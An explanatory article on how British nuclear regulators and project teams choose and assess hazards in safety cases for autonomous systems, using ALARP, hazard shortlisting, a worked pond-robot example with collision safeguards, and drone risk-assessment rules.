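# How Regulators and Project Teams Decide Which Hazards a Safety Case for an Autonomous System Must Assess

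## Safety cases, autonomous systems and the regulator's role

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, writes and owns it. The dutyholder may be a nuclear site licensee, a manufacturer or an operator. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, trace the practice to British rules of the 1980s for chemical plants that could cause major accidents. Since 2020, developers of self-driving vehicles have also had a standard for building safety cases, UL 4600.

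An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes and carries out decisions toward a goal without full, direct human control. Such systems can go wrong in more ways than any project can study in detail, so someone has to choose which dangers to analyse closely, and the regulator often takes part in that choice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear sites in Great Britain, has fairly detailed guidance on who decides what, much of which it rewrote in 2026.

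### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, calls for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence (CAE). A claim is an assertion that the dutyholder can show to be true. The argument is the reasoning that supports the claim, and the evidence is the facts on which that reasoning rests, such as calculations, test results and operating records. Suppose an autonomous robot arm sorts radioactive waste inside a sealed cell. A small part of its safety case might read as follows.

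- **Claim:** the arm cannot strike the cell wall, either in normal work or after any foreseeable fault.
- **Argument:** a steel stop halts the arm 30 centimetres short of the wall. The stop is mechanical, so it works whatever the control software commands.
- **Evidence:** a survey of the stop as installed, and a test in which engineers drove the arm into it at full speed with the heaviest permitted load.

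The reasoning is sound for the hazard it addresses, but the stop does not protect against a drum that slips from the gripper and hits the wall by itself. That is a separate hazard and needs its own claim. If nobody thought of it, the safety case will look complete even though that claim is missing.

ONR does not prescribe a notation for safety cases. Its guide repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that colourful argument diagrams can give both makers and readers too much confidence.

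### Hazard, risk and "reasonably practicable"

A hazard is a state or event that could lead to harm, such as a robot arm striking a wall. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Projects keep a hazard log, which records every hazard found, how the team treated it and why. Entries for hazards the team set aside matter as much as the rest, because a later reader may have no other way to learn why the team set them aside.

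In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the regulator, ONR, expects dutyholders to assess only risks that are reasonably foreseeable and within their control or influence. These include risks that have not yet harmed anyone.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and case law going back to 1949, a British dutyholder must keep reducing a risk until the money, time or trouble required by the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If a measure costs *C* and the harm it would avert has an expected value of *B*, the dutyholder may decline it only when *C* is greater than *k* × *B*, where *k* is well above one. Whether the dutyholder can afford the measure is irrelevant. No court has set a value for *k*. At the Sizewell B power station inquiry, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive,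 Britain's general workplace regulator, suggested a factor of up to three for workers, about two for the public at low risk, and around ten for the public at higher risk. With a factor of ten, a measure that averts £50,000 of expected harm is worth fitting if it costs up to about £500,000. ONR treats such calculations only as support for a reasoned argument.

This test may soon change. In 2025, a government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation proposed replacing gross disproportion with a broader judgement of what is proportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon, which had suggested a near-identical test, welcomed the proposal. In March 2026 the government supported all 47 of the review's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). Ministers also promised an expert panel on how regulators interpret tolerable risk, in the statement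 carried by Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported in September that the government expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if legislation is passed in time.

### Goal-setting and prescriptive rules

ALARP is an example of goal-setting regulation, which sets the required result and leaves the method to the dutyholder. A prescriptive rule sets a fixed limit, such as a maximum radiation dose, or the means of compliance. Most British nuclear licence conditions are goal-setting, as ONR tells its inspectors, but the same sites must also obey fixed dose limits.

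The difference affects who chooses the hazards. Whoever writes a rule such as "fit a mechanical stop to every arm" has already chosen the hazard and the remedy, and the project only has to comply. Under a duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, the project must find out for itself that arms hit walls. Such a duty suits new technology, for which nobody has yet written detailed rules, but it also leaves a project unsure when it has done enough.

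For familiar equipment, a dutyholder can usually skip the detailed analysis by adopting "relevant good practice", ONR's term for controls that normally reduce a given risk far enough. ONR draws these from approved codes, published guidance and established industry practice. It warns that in novel circumstances good practice is usually only a starting point, and it expects the dutyholder to argue from first principles. Autonomous systems will often be novel in this way, with more hazards to consider and fewer that a project can close by citing a code.

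### Why autonomy lengthens the list

Driverless trains have run for decades with good safety records. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to well-defined and partly controlled surroundings. On London's Docklands Light Railway, for example, physical barriers keep people off the track and signals govern every movement. A self-driving car or a factory robot that works alongside people has no such protection. Six kinds of weather, five of light, eight road layouts and ten manoeuvres make 2,400 combinations, even without counting faults. McDermid and colleagues conclude that for many autonomous systems engineers can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario, which leaves open whether they have considered enough of them.

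Goals are a second source of hazards. A person told to drive from York to London works out the details without instruction, including what to do about a fallen branch or an ambulance. When a machine drives instead, its designers must anticipate those details or accept whatever it does, and each detail they miss is a possible hazard.

Developers train a machine-learning component on examples, without specifying exactly what it should do. The component can fail even when nothing is broken, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in an unusual pose. McDermid and colleagues have engineers look first for errors in how the system perceives its surroundings, and then for decisions that would be dangerous even if it perceived them perfectly. The robot arm might mistake a full drum for an empty one, or it might recognise the drum correctly but swing it over the one fragile pipe in the cell.

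Autonomy also changes the human role. Shared control, where the machine drives and a person supervises, may carry higher risk than full automation, because people supervise poorly and handovers go wrong. But full automation can turn a routine failure into a new entry in the hazard log. If a vessel with no crew loses propulsion or its radio link, nobody is aboard to deal with it.

McDermid and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering still applies; engineers still look for single points of failure. But a longer list of hazards makes it necessary to shortlist, or choose which ones to analyse in detail. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006, said a common fault of bad safety cases was treating trivial and catastrophic hazards equally.

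### Three decisions that people run together

When someone reports that "the regulator agreed the hazards", they may mean any of three things.

The first step is to define the scope, meaning which system the safety case covers, what the system does and where it operates. For vehicles, engineers call the last of these the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the places, speeds, weather and light for which they design the system. McDermid and colleagues use "operational domain model" for the same idea beyond road vehicles. The top claim in Wagner and Carlan's framework is that the automated driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD, so the claim is undefined until the ODD is fixed. Scope also determines the hazards, since the same humanoid robot poses different dangers in a factory and in a retirement home. The dutyholder normally sets the scope, or a design company does so before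 any operator holds a licence, and ONR expects the safety case to state its boundaries, assumptions and time limits. Narrowing the ODD can legitimately shorten the hazard list, but only if something keeps the system inside it. A delivery robot whose ODD excludes snow still needs a safe response when snow begins to fall.

The dutyholder also makes the second decision, which hazards to shortlist, though its engineers usually do the work. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) says that dutyholders must show they understand and control a site's hazards, and that their assessment should cover all significant ones, in more depth where the risk is greater. Designers and contractors have duties of their own, but the licensee has the prime responsibility and cannot delegate it. The licensee is therefore still accountable for any hazard left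 off a shortlist that a consultant drew up. ONR influences the shortlist by publishing principles on how to identify and screen hazards, and through inspectors' questions, which a sensible project team will treat as hints about what to assess.

The regulator separately decides what to examine itself. Its level of involvement is how much it examines rather than relying on the applicant or a delegate. Under ONR's *Risk-informed and targeted engagements (RITE)* (2024), inspectors focus on the most serious risks, the least well-controlled hazards, and areas where they need to establish compliance with the law. They are also more likely to examine novel analysis and heavy reliance on procedures where the potential harm is great. Within those areas, they take a sample and record why they chose it. ONR acknowledges that sampling can miss shortfalls and says that the ultimate legal duties stay with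 the dutyholder.

An inspector who spends a month on battery fires is deciding how to use her own time. She is not telling the project that collisions matter less, or taking on any liability for them. In its consultation on the draft principles, ONR (2026) tries to make this clearer by renaming one set of its numerical benchmarks "Regulatory Focus Levels". These show inspectors where to stop pressing for improvements. They are not targets for dutyholders, whose ALARP duty still applies when risks are below those levels.

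A regulator who relies on samples depends on what the project supplies. Wagner and Carlan write that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic accounts of risk. They offer no count to support this, and they have a stake in the issue because both work for a company that helps developers build safety cases. If they are even partly right, an inspector who sees only the shortlist will learn little about the hazards that never reached it. The full hazard log, which includes the reasons for setting hazards aside, reveals more.

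### From concept to review

The table gives the ordinary order of work and the points at which a regulator can enter.

| Step | What the project produces | Where a regulator can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operation | The system's purpose, its ODD and the tasks left to people | Early talks on strategy and on any unusual method |
| Hazard list | Scenarios and hazards, in the hazard log | Questions about gaps; joint exercises such as regulatory sandboxes |
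| Shortlist | Hazards for detailed analysis, with reasons for setting the others aside | Challenge to those reasons |
| Safety requirements | What the design must do, or never do, about each hazard | Assessment of the design, with a possible hold point before construction |
| Evidence | Analysis, simulation, tests and operating data | Sampling of the evidence |
| Review | Independent scrutiny, a decision on use, then upkeep | Formal permission, inspection and periodic review |

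McDermid and colleagues divide the same work into eight phases, from the operating context to verification, and expect teams to return to earlier phases as the design changes. They do not give shortlisting its own phase. They also admit that their method does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs, which leaves that judgement to the project and its reviewers.

Work on a safety case continues after the regulator grants permission. British nuclear licensees must review their safety cases periodically, and ONR would want a robust justification for any gap longer than ten years. For self-driving vehicles, Wagner and Carlan want operators to continuously monitor indicators attached to individual claims. If a claim proves false, the operators may ground the fleet.

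The earlier a regulator gets involved, the more it can change. If it doubts the arm's reach at the concept stage, the designers might move the wall on a drawing. After construction, the same doubt leads to extra tests, restrictions on use or a refusal. ONR therefore wants confidence before construction starts that the physical layout does not rule out safe operation, and it lists ALARP arguments added after the decisions were made as a symptom of a poor safety case. Early involvement could make a regulator less independent, however, because a regulator who helped draw up a hazard list may later find it awkward to call the list inadequate. ONR says inspectors may offer guidance but must form their own judgement in the end, which does little to resolve this difficulty.

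Evidence on how this works in practice comes from published methods and constructed examples, legal rules, joint trial exercises, regulators' statements, accidents, and the first safety cases for advanced AI models. These sources show how people choose hazards and sometimes what they missed, but they are much weaker evidence on whether involving a regulator earlier produces a better list. ONR calls early engagement good practice and has set up a group of regulators to resolve issues sooner in major programmes, but its safety case guide gives no outcome data to support the advice. A fair test would compare similar projects that met their regulator early and late, and count the serious hazards each missed. Comparing past projects without matching them would mislead, because regulators tend to focus on the riskiest and most novel projects, where more is likely to go wrong whenever the regulator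 gets involved.

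## How a long list of hazards is cut down, and what each remaining hazard requires

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, describe a safety case for a robot that nobody has built. The robot would float on a pond where spent reactor fuel lies in more than ten metres of water, and map the contents so that workers can plan how to remove them. A machine-learning image classifier would help it recognise what is in the pond, and a program of explicit rules would steer it. ONR and Sellafield Ltd, which runs the Sellafield nuclear site, commented on the safety case but had no robot to approve.

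The research group Autonomy and Verification hosts the full case online as linked pages, each with one claim, argument or item of evidence. Many pages have blanks where a real project would put its own figures. The main argument is in *Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate*.

### The preliminary hazard analysis

Before settling a robot's design, a team does a preliminary hazard analysis, which is a study of what could go wrong. Anderson and Dennis call it probably the most crucial task in the robot's development, because it keeps engineers from building unnecessary safeguards. They don't think autonomy alone justifies adding a safeguard. The team studies the robot together with its task and location, in normal and abnormal operation, through every phase of its life.

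The safety case sorts hazards into four groups: radiological, conventional, physical security and cyber security. A radiation dose from spilled pond water would be a radiological hazard, and an injury to a worker lifting the robot would be a conventional one. An intruder tampering with the robot would be a physical security hazard, and a forged steering command would be a cyber security hazard. Anderson and Dennis write that the robot could hit the pond's structure or contents, splash contaminated water with its propellers, fail completely and be impossible to retrieve, or ignite hydrogen at the surface.

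Anderson and Dennis treat only collision in full. They assume that the preliminary analysis selected it and do not carry out that analysis, so their example is more useful for learning how to argue about a shortlisted hazard than for learning how to make the shortlist. A real project would have to write the missing hazard report, and much of its safety case would depend on it. In the published case, Autonomy and Verification's *Hazard identification, security and analysis report* supports ten separate claims and arguments, including the argument that the hazard list is complete.

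The choice of scope had already removed some hazards. Autonomy and Verification's *Assumptions* leaves recovery, maintenance and disposal to separate safety cases, and excludes any danger from the data that the robot collects. Excluding that danger is hard to reconcile with the main argument, in which the robot's chief benefit is a map that lets workers target the right places and spend less time beside the pond. A map that showed fuel in the wrong place could keep them there longer.

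### Merging, ranking and excluding

Like ONR, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects dutyholders to assess only reasonably foreseeable hazards, because a duty to assess every hazard would be an "excessive and largely useless burden". A dutyholder must still assess an event it cannot prevent if it can reduce the consequences. For example, the pond's operator cannot stop a storm from cutting the site's power, but it can choose what the robot does when the power goes out.

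Hazards that end in the same harm can share one analysis. The pond robot might hit a wall because its classifier missed the wall, because a propeller jammed at full power, or because someone entered the wrong survey track. Each of these could damage the pond lining and cause a leak, so the hazard log needs one entry for collision with three causes under it. Autonomy and Verification's *All hazards are tolerable and ALARP holistically* also analyses two hazards, collision and splash, together because cutting power to the propellers ends both. The joint analysis shows that the same rule-based program handles both hazards, which makes it a single point of failure.

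A team that merges hazards must add up how often they occur. The published figures allow up to two dangerous failures a year for collision and two for splash, for a total of four. Keeping the figure of two after merging them would understate the risk by half.

Most teams rank hazards using a matrix of likelihood and severity. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, point out that severity scales often distinguish people involved in the work from bystanders, and that this distinction is less clear when a machine has no operator.

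For the pond, Autonomy and Verification put the worst dose from a leak or splash at zero for the public and under 2 millisieverts (mSv) for a nearby worker. Anderson (2022), in *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments*, equates 0.01 mSv with a 100-gram bag of Brazil nuts, which are slightly radioactive, so 2 mSv is about 200 bags. Both hazards are in category C, the least demanding of the three safety categories in the nuclear standard.

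Another reason for ranking collision with the pond's contents as minor is that a gripper hanging from a crane and working without a map could do as much damage or more. This comparison is fair only if the new risk replaces the old one, but the gripper still goes into the pond after the survey, so the robot's collisions add to the gripper's. The argument therefore works only if the map saves enough gripper time to offset the robot's collisions.

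Limiting the ODD removes whole families of hazards at once. A robot confined to one indoor pond will never meet a child, a cyclist or a wave. But the ODD must be described in enough detail to show which hazards remain. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) give the example of an office robot whose ODD lists "walls" and "doors" without their materials. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a glass door, so the description leaves out a hazard. Too much detail, however, creates more combinations than anyone can analyse.

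An autonomous system can stray outside its ODD, so Hawkins and colleagues devote a stage of their method to showing that the system detects the boundary, crosses it safely in either direction and has a low-risk way to operate outside it.

### When a risk is low enough to set aside

British figures for tolerable risk grew out of the Sizewell B inquiry. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power stations. HSE's response, which it revised in 1992, divided risk into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry.

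HSE sets the upper limit for a worker's annual risk of death at about 1 in 1,000. For members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. For both groups, an annual risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The ALARP duty still applies below that level, but HSE would not usually press for further reductions unless a reasonably practicable measure was available. European railway rules use the same idea to screen hazards.

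Comparing a collision in the pond with these figures requires a rough conversion from radiation dose to risk of death. Radiation specialists commonly assume that each sievert adds about a 5% chance of fatal cancer, so 2 mSv would add about 1 in 10,000. If all four failures a year led to an accident and the same worker took the full dose each time, that worker's annual risk would be about 4 in 10,000. That is below the upper line for workers but 400 times the broadly acceptable level, so the team could not set the hazard aside without a safeguard.

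Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise the way companies use such targets. The limit concerns a person's total risk, but it is easy to apply it to each hazard separately by mistake. A worker exposed to fifty hazards, each with a risk just under 1 in a million, faces a total risk of nearly 50 in a million. Autonomy and Verification acknowledge a similar gap in their figures, which omit other activities and ageing equipment that a real safety case would have to include.

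A team can also set a hazard aside by showing that the harm cannot happen. Anderson suggests that the collision hazard might disappear if analysis showed that the robot's greatest kinetic energy, ½*mv*², could not damage the pond, and that damage to the contents raised no safety concern. A hypothetical 50-kilogram robot moving at half a metre per second carries 6.25 joules, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar gains in a fall of 64 centimetres. Engineers would still have to find out how much impact energy the lining can withstand at its weakest point, but they could do that without knowing anything about the image classifier.

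Operators remotely controlled a robot called Vega as it surveyed contamination in a ventilation channel at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. According to Anderson, Vega's safety case treated collision as a hazard that needed no mitigation, while the risk of losing the robot called for a lanyard to pull it out. RAIN (2022), the research programme that developed Vega, describes contamination of the robot as the only significant hazard. The amount of work a collision hazard requires can therefore vary greatly, depending on what the machine might hit.

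### Finding hazards in the machine's own decisions

A team can screen only the hazards that somebody has written down. The SACE method, from Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, helps a team find hazards that arise when a machine makes its own decisions. The team first defines the ODD and the operating scenarios within it, then breaks each scenario into steps. Some steps are yes-or-no questions about the surroundings, such as whether an obstacle lies ahead, and others are decisions. For each decision, the team lists the options and considers them in light of both the actual surroundings and the machine's model of them.

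Hawkins and colleagues work this through for a robot that meets an object indoors. The table adapts their analysis to the pond.

| Wall ahead? | Robot believes there is a wall? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep course and speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Keep course but slow down | Gentler collision |
| Yes | Yes | Steer away | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | No collision, but possible obstruction |
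| Yes | No | Keep course and speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop and wait | Needless stop |
| No | No | Keep course and speed | Safe |

The team then writes each dangerous row as a hazardous scenario, made up of what the machine is doing, the state of the surroundings and the decision. In one scenario for the pond, the robot is following its survey track, a wall lies across the track, and the robot keeps its course and speed. The team leaves out the robot's belief because Hawkins and colleagues treat a false belief as a possible cause of the hazard, not part of it. The two rows that end in a full-speed collision therefore become one scenario, but they still need different evidence because one comes from a bad decision and the other from bad perception.

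False alarms can also cause harm. A car that brakes for a cyclist who is not there may cause a rear-end collision. A needless stop in the pond does little harm by itself, but Anderson and Dennis warn that frequent trips wear out a safety device and encourage operators to ignore or disable it.

SACE does not specify which scenarios a team should shortlist. Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". They leave hazards unrelated to autonomy to ordinary safety analysis, so a team that used SACE alone could miss the hydrogen at the pond's surface.

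The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying hazards* states that nobody can prove a team has correctly identified every hazard, so it calls for sufficient confidence instead. Hawkins and colleagues propose building that confidence through independent review, simulation, and comparison of the scenarios with data from machines in use.

### Why likelihood is a weak guide for learned components

For a machine-learning component, the likelihood in a risk matrix may be little better than a guess, partly because it is hard to decide which errors count as dangerous failures. If the pond robot's classifier mistakes a fuel container for a lump of debris, the robot will still steer around it. For the collision hazard, the dangerous errors are missed obstacles.

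Test scores also use the wrong unit, since they give errors per image and a hazard log needs failures per year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier misses 1% of obstacles in its test images, and that the robot approaches a wall 200 times a year and takes ten images on each approach. If sediment that hides the wall in one image hides it in all ten, the robot will miss the wall about twice a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the wall in all ten images is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10²⁰, so the robot will almost never miss it. The test score is 1% in both cases. The true rate depends on how errors cluster in this pond, which can't be determined from test images taken elsewhere.

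A review that ONR commissioned found that malfunctions in machine-learning systems are hard to interpret because the systems are opaque, and that methods for validating them were still under development. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend bringing machine-learning specialists into the hazard analysis, starting with a limited deployment, and assuming the worst case where necessary. Participants in a British nuclear sandbox likewise advised projects to assume that the AI fails. This approach is more cautious, but it ranks hazards by severity alone, so nearly every hazard with a serious outcome stays on the shortlist.

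### What an assessment is worth

Each assessment costs money, and decision theory offers a formal test of whether to pay for one. An assessment is worth the expected loss that it avoids because its result could change a decision. Let *a* be an action open to the team, *L(a)* the total cost of that action including any harm that follows, *r* the result of the assessment, and E the average over what might turn out to be true. Then:

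Value = min*ₐ* E[*L(a)*] − E*ᵣ*[ min*ₐ* E[*L(a)* | *r*] ]

The first term is the expected cost of the best action the team can choose now. The second is the expected cost if the team waits for the assessment's result and then chooses the best action. The team then subtracts the cost of the assessment from the difference. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the two terms are equal and the assessment is worth nothing, however serious the hazard is.

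In an invented example, a design has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe design will cause a loss of £5m. An assessment that always gives the right answer costs £0.1m, and a fix that removes the danger completely costs £0.8m.

Without the assessment, the team would leave the design alone, because the expected loss of £0.5m is less than the £0.8m cost of fixing it. With the assessment, the team would fix the design only if the assessment showed it was unsafe, at an expected cost of 10% × £0.8m, or £0.08m. The assessment is worth £0.5m − £0.08m = £0.42m before its own cost, and £0.32m after.

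Now suppose that a simple barrier would remove the same danger for £0.02m. The team would fit it if there were no assessment, but only 10% of the time after an assessment, which would cut the barrier's expected cost to £0.002m. The assessment is therefore worth £0.018m, less than a fifth of its price, so the team should fit the barrier without assessing the danger.

With the other figures unchanged, the assessment pays for itself when the remedy costs between about £0.11m and £4m. If the remedy costs less than that, the team may as well buy it without the assessment. If it costs more, the assessment saves little even when it finds a problem, because the remedy costs nearly as much as the loss it would prevent.

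The example assumes that the team knows the probability that the design is unsafe, that the fix works fully and costs the same whenever the team buys it, and that the assessment causes no delay. If the assessment missed one unsafe design in five, its value before subtracting its price would fall from £0.42m to about £0.34m. Changing the probability has a larger effect. With the £0.8m fix, a perfect assessment is worth £0.56m if the chance of an unsafe design is 30%, but only £0.042m, less than its price, if the chance is 1%. For a learned component, a team may not know whether the chance is closer to 30% or 1%.

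The calculation also gives a pound of harm the same weight as a pound of expense. In British law, the ALARP test gives harm to people extra weight. If the £5m represents such harm and the factor is two, the expected harm of £0.5m counts as £1m. That is more than the £0.8m cost of the fix, so the dutyholder must fix the design unless it can show that the design is safe. The assessment is then worth £0.72m, because nine times out of ten it saves the dutyholder the cost of the fix. This gives the dutyholder a strong incentive to get a reassuring answer, so the regulator has good reason to check who did the assessment and how.

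Even with more accurate prices, expected loss would not account for who suffers the harm, and the workers beside the pond do not pay for the assessment. The method would also treat a certain loss of £0.5m as equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing £5m, which few people would accept if the larger loss were an irreversible release of radioactive material. It would also leave out what later projects could learn, which may be a large part of the value when the technology is new. Anderson and Dennis, like ONR, give cost-benefit analysis only a modest role.

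### Collision, first method: a mechanical guard

A collision could damage the pond's lining and cause a leak from the top five centimetres of the pond. Anderson and Dennis offer two safeguards against collision and expect a real project to need only one. In Autonomy and Verification's *Hazard 1 is mitigated and managed (Collision)*, the top claim rests on an argument for each safeguard and a third argument that the team has planned how to recover the robot if the safeguard fails. Whichever safeguard the project chooses, a wall around the pond can contain the leak, and workers within ten metres of the edge wear protective clothing.

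The first safeguard works like a cat's whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it trips a microswitch, relays open and the propellers lose power. The guard contains no software. It is also crude, since it stops a robot that could have steered away. In normal operation the AI keeps the robot clear of the walls, but Autonomy and Verification's *Collision Method 1 Using an Engineered SSC* makes only one claim about the AI: that it will not challenge the guard more than twice a year. (An SSC is a structure, system or component.)

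The guard must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. At that failure rate, the four demands a year from collision and splash together would lead to 0.0004 accidents a year, or one in 2,500 years. With the earlier conversion, the worker's annual risk of death falls to about 4 in 100 million. These figures hold only if protection against splashes is equally reliable, and contact-sensing whiskers alone could not provide that protection.

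Autonomy and Verification's *Design and implementation of the Collision Avoidance guard is adequate* lists the evidence that a project would need:

- a development process in line with IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, with independent design and verification of the guard;
- an analysis of how each part can fail, how often and with what effect;
- tests of every function, and a design that cuts propeller power if the guard's own supply fails;
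- a calculation that the worst remaining impact, plus a margin, carries less energy than the hazard analysis found unsafe.

Engineers know how to produce all of this without having to explain the image classifier. Anderson also prefers a simple guard of this kind for an off-the-shelf robot, because the buyer can rarely reconstruct how the manufacturer developed the robot, and a record of past use does not give enough confidence.

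The weak point is the reliability figure. *Autonomy and Verification* acknowledges that one failure in 10,000 would be hard to achieve even with four redundant channels and components of the highest safety rating, and suggests a short-range sonar as an additional safeguard. A team would need about 30,000 trips without a failure to demonstrate the figure with 95% confidence by testing alone. This is practical, since a test rig that pressed a whisker every ten seconds would take three and a half days, but it would not show how the switches behave after a year in pond water.

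The guard also keeps the risk fairly low if we assume that the AI always fails. With the invented figure of 200 approaches to a wall each year, there would be 200 demands on the guard and an expected 0.02 collision accidents a year. The worker's risk would be about 2 in a million, slightly above the broadly acceptable level. If the possible dose were much larger, a better guard would be needed under the same assumption.

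### Collision, second method: rules that engineers can verify

The second safeguard lets the robot steer away from obstacles. A conventional collision sensor, using ultrasound or lidar, works alongside the image classifier. If either detects an obstacle, the rule-based program selects how to avoid it and conventional control software moves the propellers. The AI is now part of the safeguard, so the safety case needs evidence that the AI decides correctly.

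That evidence comes mainly from model checking, a form of formal verification in which a tool explores every state the rules can reach and checks that none breaks the requirement. Anderson and Dennis point to tools that check the actual code instead of a simplified model of it. But the number of states grows quickly. According to Autonomy and Verification's *Assumptions*, a separate list for this method, a check with more than about 16 events and actions is likely to take over 24 hours, so the rules must stay simple. Anderson and Dennis knew of no tool of this kind that could also check timing, so they add a timer that stops the robot if it has not acted soon enough.

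The safety case in Autonomy and Verification's *The SIS, of which the SIF is part, is adequately safe* makes no claim about the image classifier. SIS stands for safety instrumented system, and SIF for safety instrumented function. The safety case relies on the collision sensor, the verified rules, and runtime monitors that check whether the robot's decisions stay within set limits. The monitors and the rules use the same sensors, so a blind sensor could give both wrong input.

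In the published figures, the sensor and the decision-making each have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the total is rounded up to 3 in 10,000. With four challenges a year, that gives 0.0012 accidents a year, three times the rate for the mechanical guard. Those four challenges result largely from failures of the image classifier. If the classifier failed a hundred times as often, the accident rate would rise a hundredfold. So the calculation still depends on the classifier, even though the safety case formally makes no claim for it.

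| | Mechanical guard | Verified rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | Cut propeller power on contact | Detect the obstacle, then steer away or stop in time |
| Main claim | The guard works when the AI fails | The collision sensor detects obstacles and the rules respond correctly |
| Main evidence | Failure analysis, full functional tests, impact-energy calculation | Model checking, development records for the sensor, runtime monitors |
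| Chief doubt | Whether the guard can reach 1 failure in 10,000 | Sensor errors, timing and immature tools |
| Accidents a year, as published | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |

Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain in 2023 that a project could use the first method straight away. The second needed better tools first, because the available ones were academic software that relied on Java, which is not designed for safety-critical control. Even with better tools, the cheap guard might be necessary. *Autonomy and Verification* suggests that ONR could regard the guard as a practicable addition to the second method, and therefore part of what ALARP requires, even for doses below 2 mSv.

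Later work at the University of Manchester applied part of the second method to a real robot. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) fitted a verified stopping function to a four-wheeled inspection robot and tested it in a laboratory and in a simulated nuclear waste store. In Benjumea's list of requirements, the hazard is a collision that damages equipment and disperses radioactive material, and the safety function is to prevent collisions. Benjumea and colleagues verified the requirement that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres.

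The requirement applies only "when it detects" a wall, so the proof does not rule out a collision with a wall the robot fails to detect. Benjumea and colleagues state that they did not verify the low-level sensor processing, the software that carries messages between components, or the safety of the system as a whole. Stopping distance also matters, because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers five centimetres in a tenth of a second. A safety case would need separate evidence on detection and braking to use this proof in support of a claim that the robot will not hit the wall.

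### Published templates

Several groups have published templates for these arguments so that projects don't have to write them from scratch. Wagner and Carlan's framework provides them for self-driving vehicles, and SACE includes argument patterns for each of its stages. The templates from Bloomfield and colleagues also cover the choice of hazards, and divide a hazard analysis into six claims. Three are that the analysis has suitable risk criteria, a suitable process and competent people. The other three are that the team has identified all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls.

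Bloomfield and colleagues suggest evidence for each claim, such as minutes of review meetings, simulation results and incident reports. They also list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and possible replies. For example, if nobody can find a workable control for a hazard, the team might redesign the system, restrict its use, or ask whether anyone should tolerate the risk. The defeaters are probably the most useful part of the template for shortlisting, because the team has to write down why its list might be wrong.

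A completed template can still be a poor safety case. The pond robot's pages have blanks for almost everything, including an impact-energy margin of "n%", and a team could fill them all with optimistic figures. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their templates as scaffolding for a team's own reasoning, so the quality of the result depends on the team and its reviewers.

The Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives for autonomous systems (SCSC, 2022) cover software, system design and the whole machine. The club says their theoretical basis is stronger than their practical one, although several projects have used them. McDermid and colleagues object that general frameworks of this kind lack objective criteria for judging whether a project complies. The club also gives no guidance on when a project should talk to its regulator or what they should discuss, because it says this depends on the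 industry.

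## Rules for drones, aircraft and railways

The pond robot's designers would have to draw up their own list of hazards and defend it. For drones, aircraft and railways, regulators have set procedures for parts of this work. Drone operators start from two kinds of fatal accident that the authorities have already chosen. Aircraft manufacturers start from published design requirements. Railway companies write their own hazard lists, but a legal rule determines which of those hazards they must analyse.

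### Drones: two harms and one score

Drone rules in Europe and Britain have three categories. "Open" flights pose little risk and need no prior authorisation, while "certified" flights face controls like those for ordinary aircraft. The "specific" category falls between these two, and its operators submit a risk assessment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires the authority to evaluate that assessment and the robustness of the proposed safeguards before it authorises the flights.

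The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a recognised way to do the assessment. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, published the current international version, 2.5, in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2025) adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 and left its guidance on version 2.0 in force.

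JARUS limits SORA to two harms: the death of an uninvolved person on the ground, and deaths in a collision with a crewed aircraft. A motor fault, a gust, a pilot's mistake and a software error all matter because they can lead to "loss of control of the operation". In that state, the outcome depends largely on luck, or no contingency procedure can deal with it. SORA groups these causes under loss of control for every drone, much as the pond robot's team merged several causes under one entry for collision.

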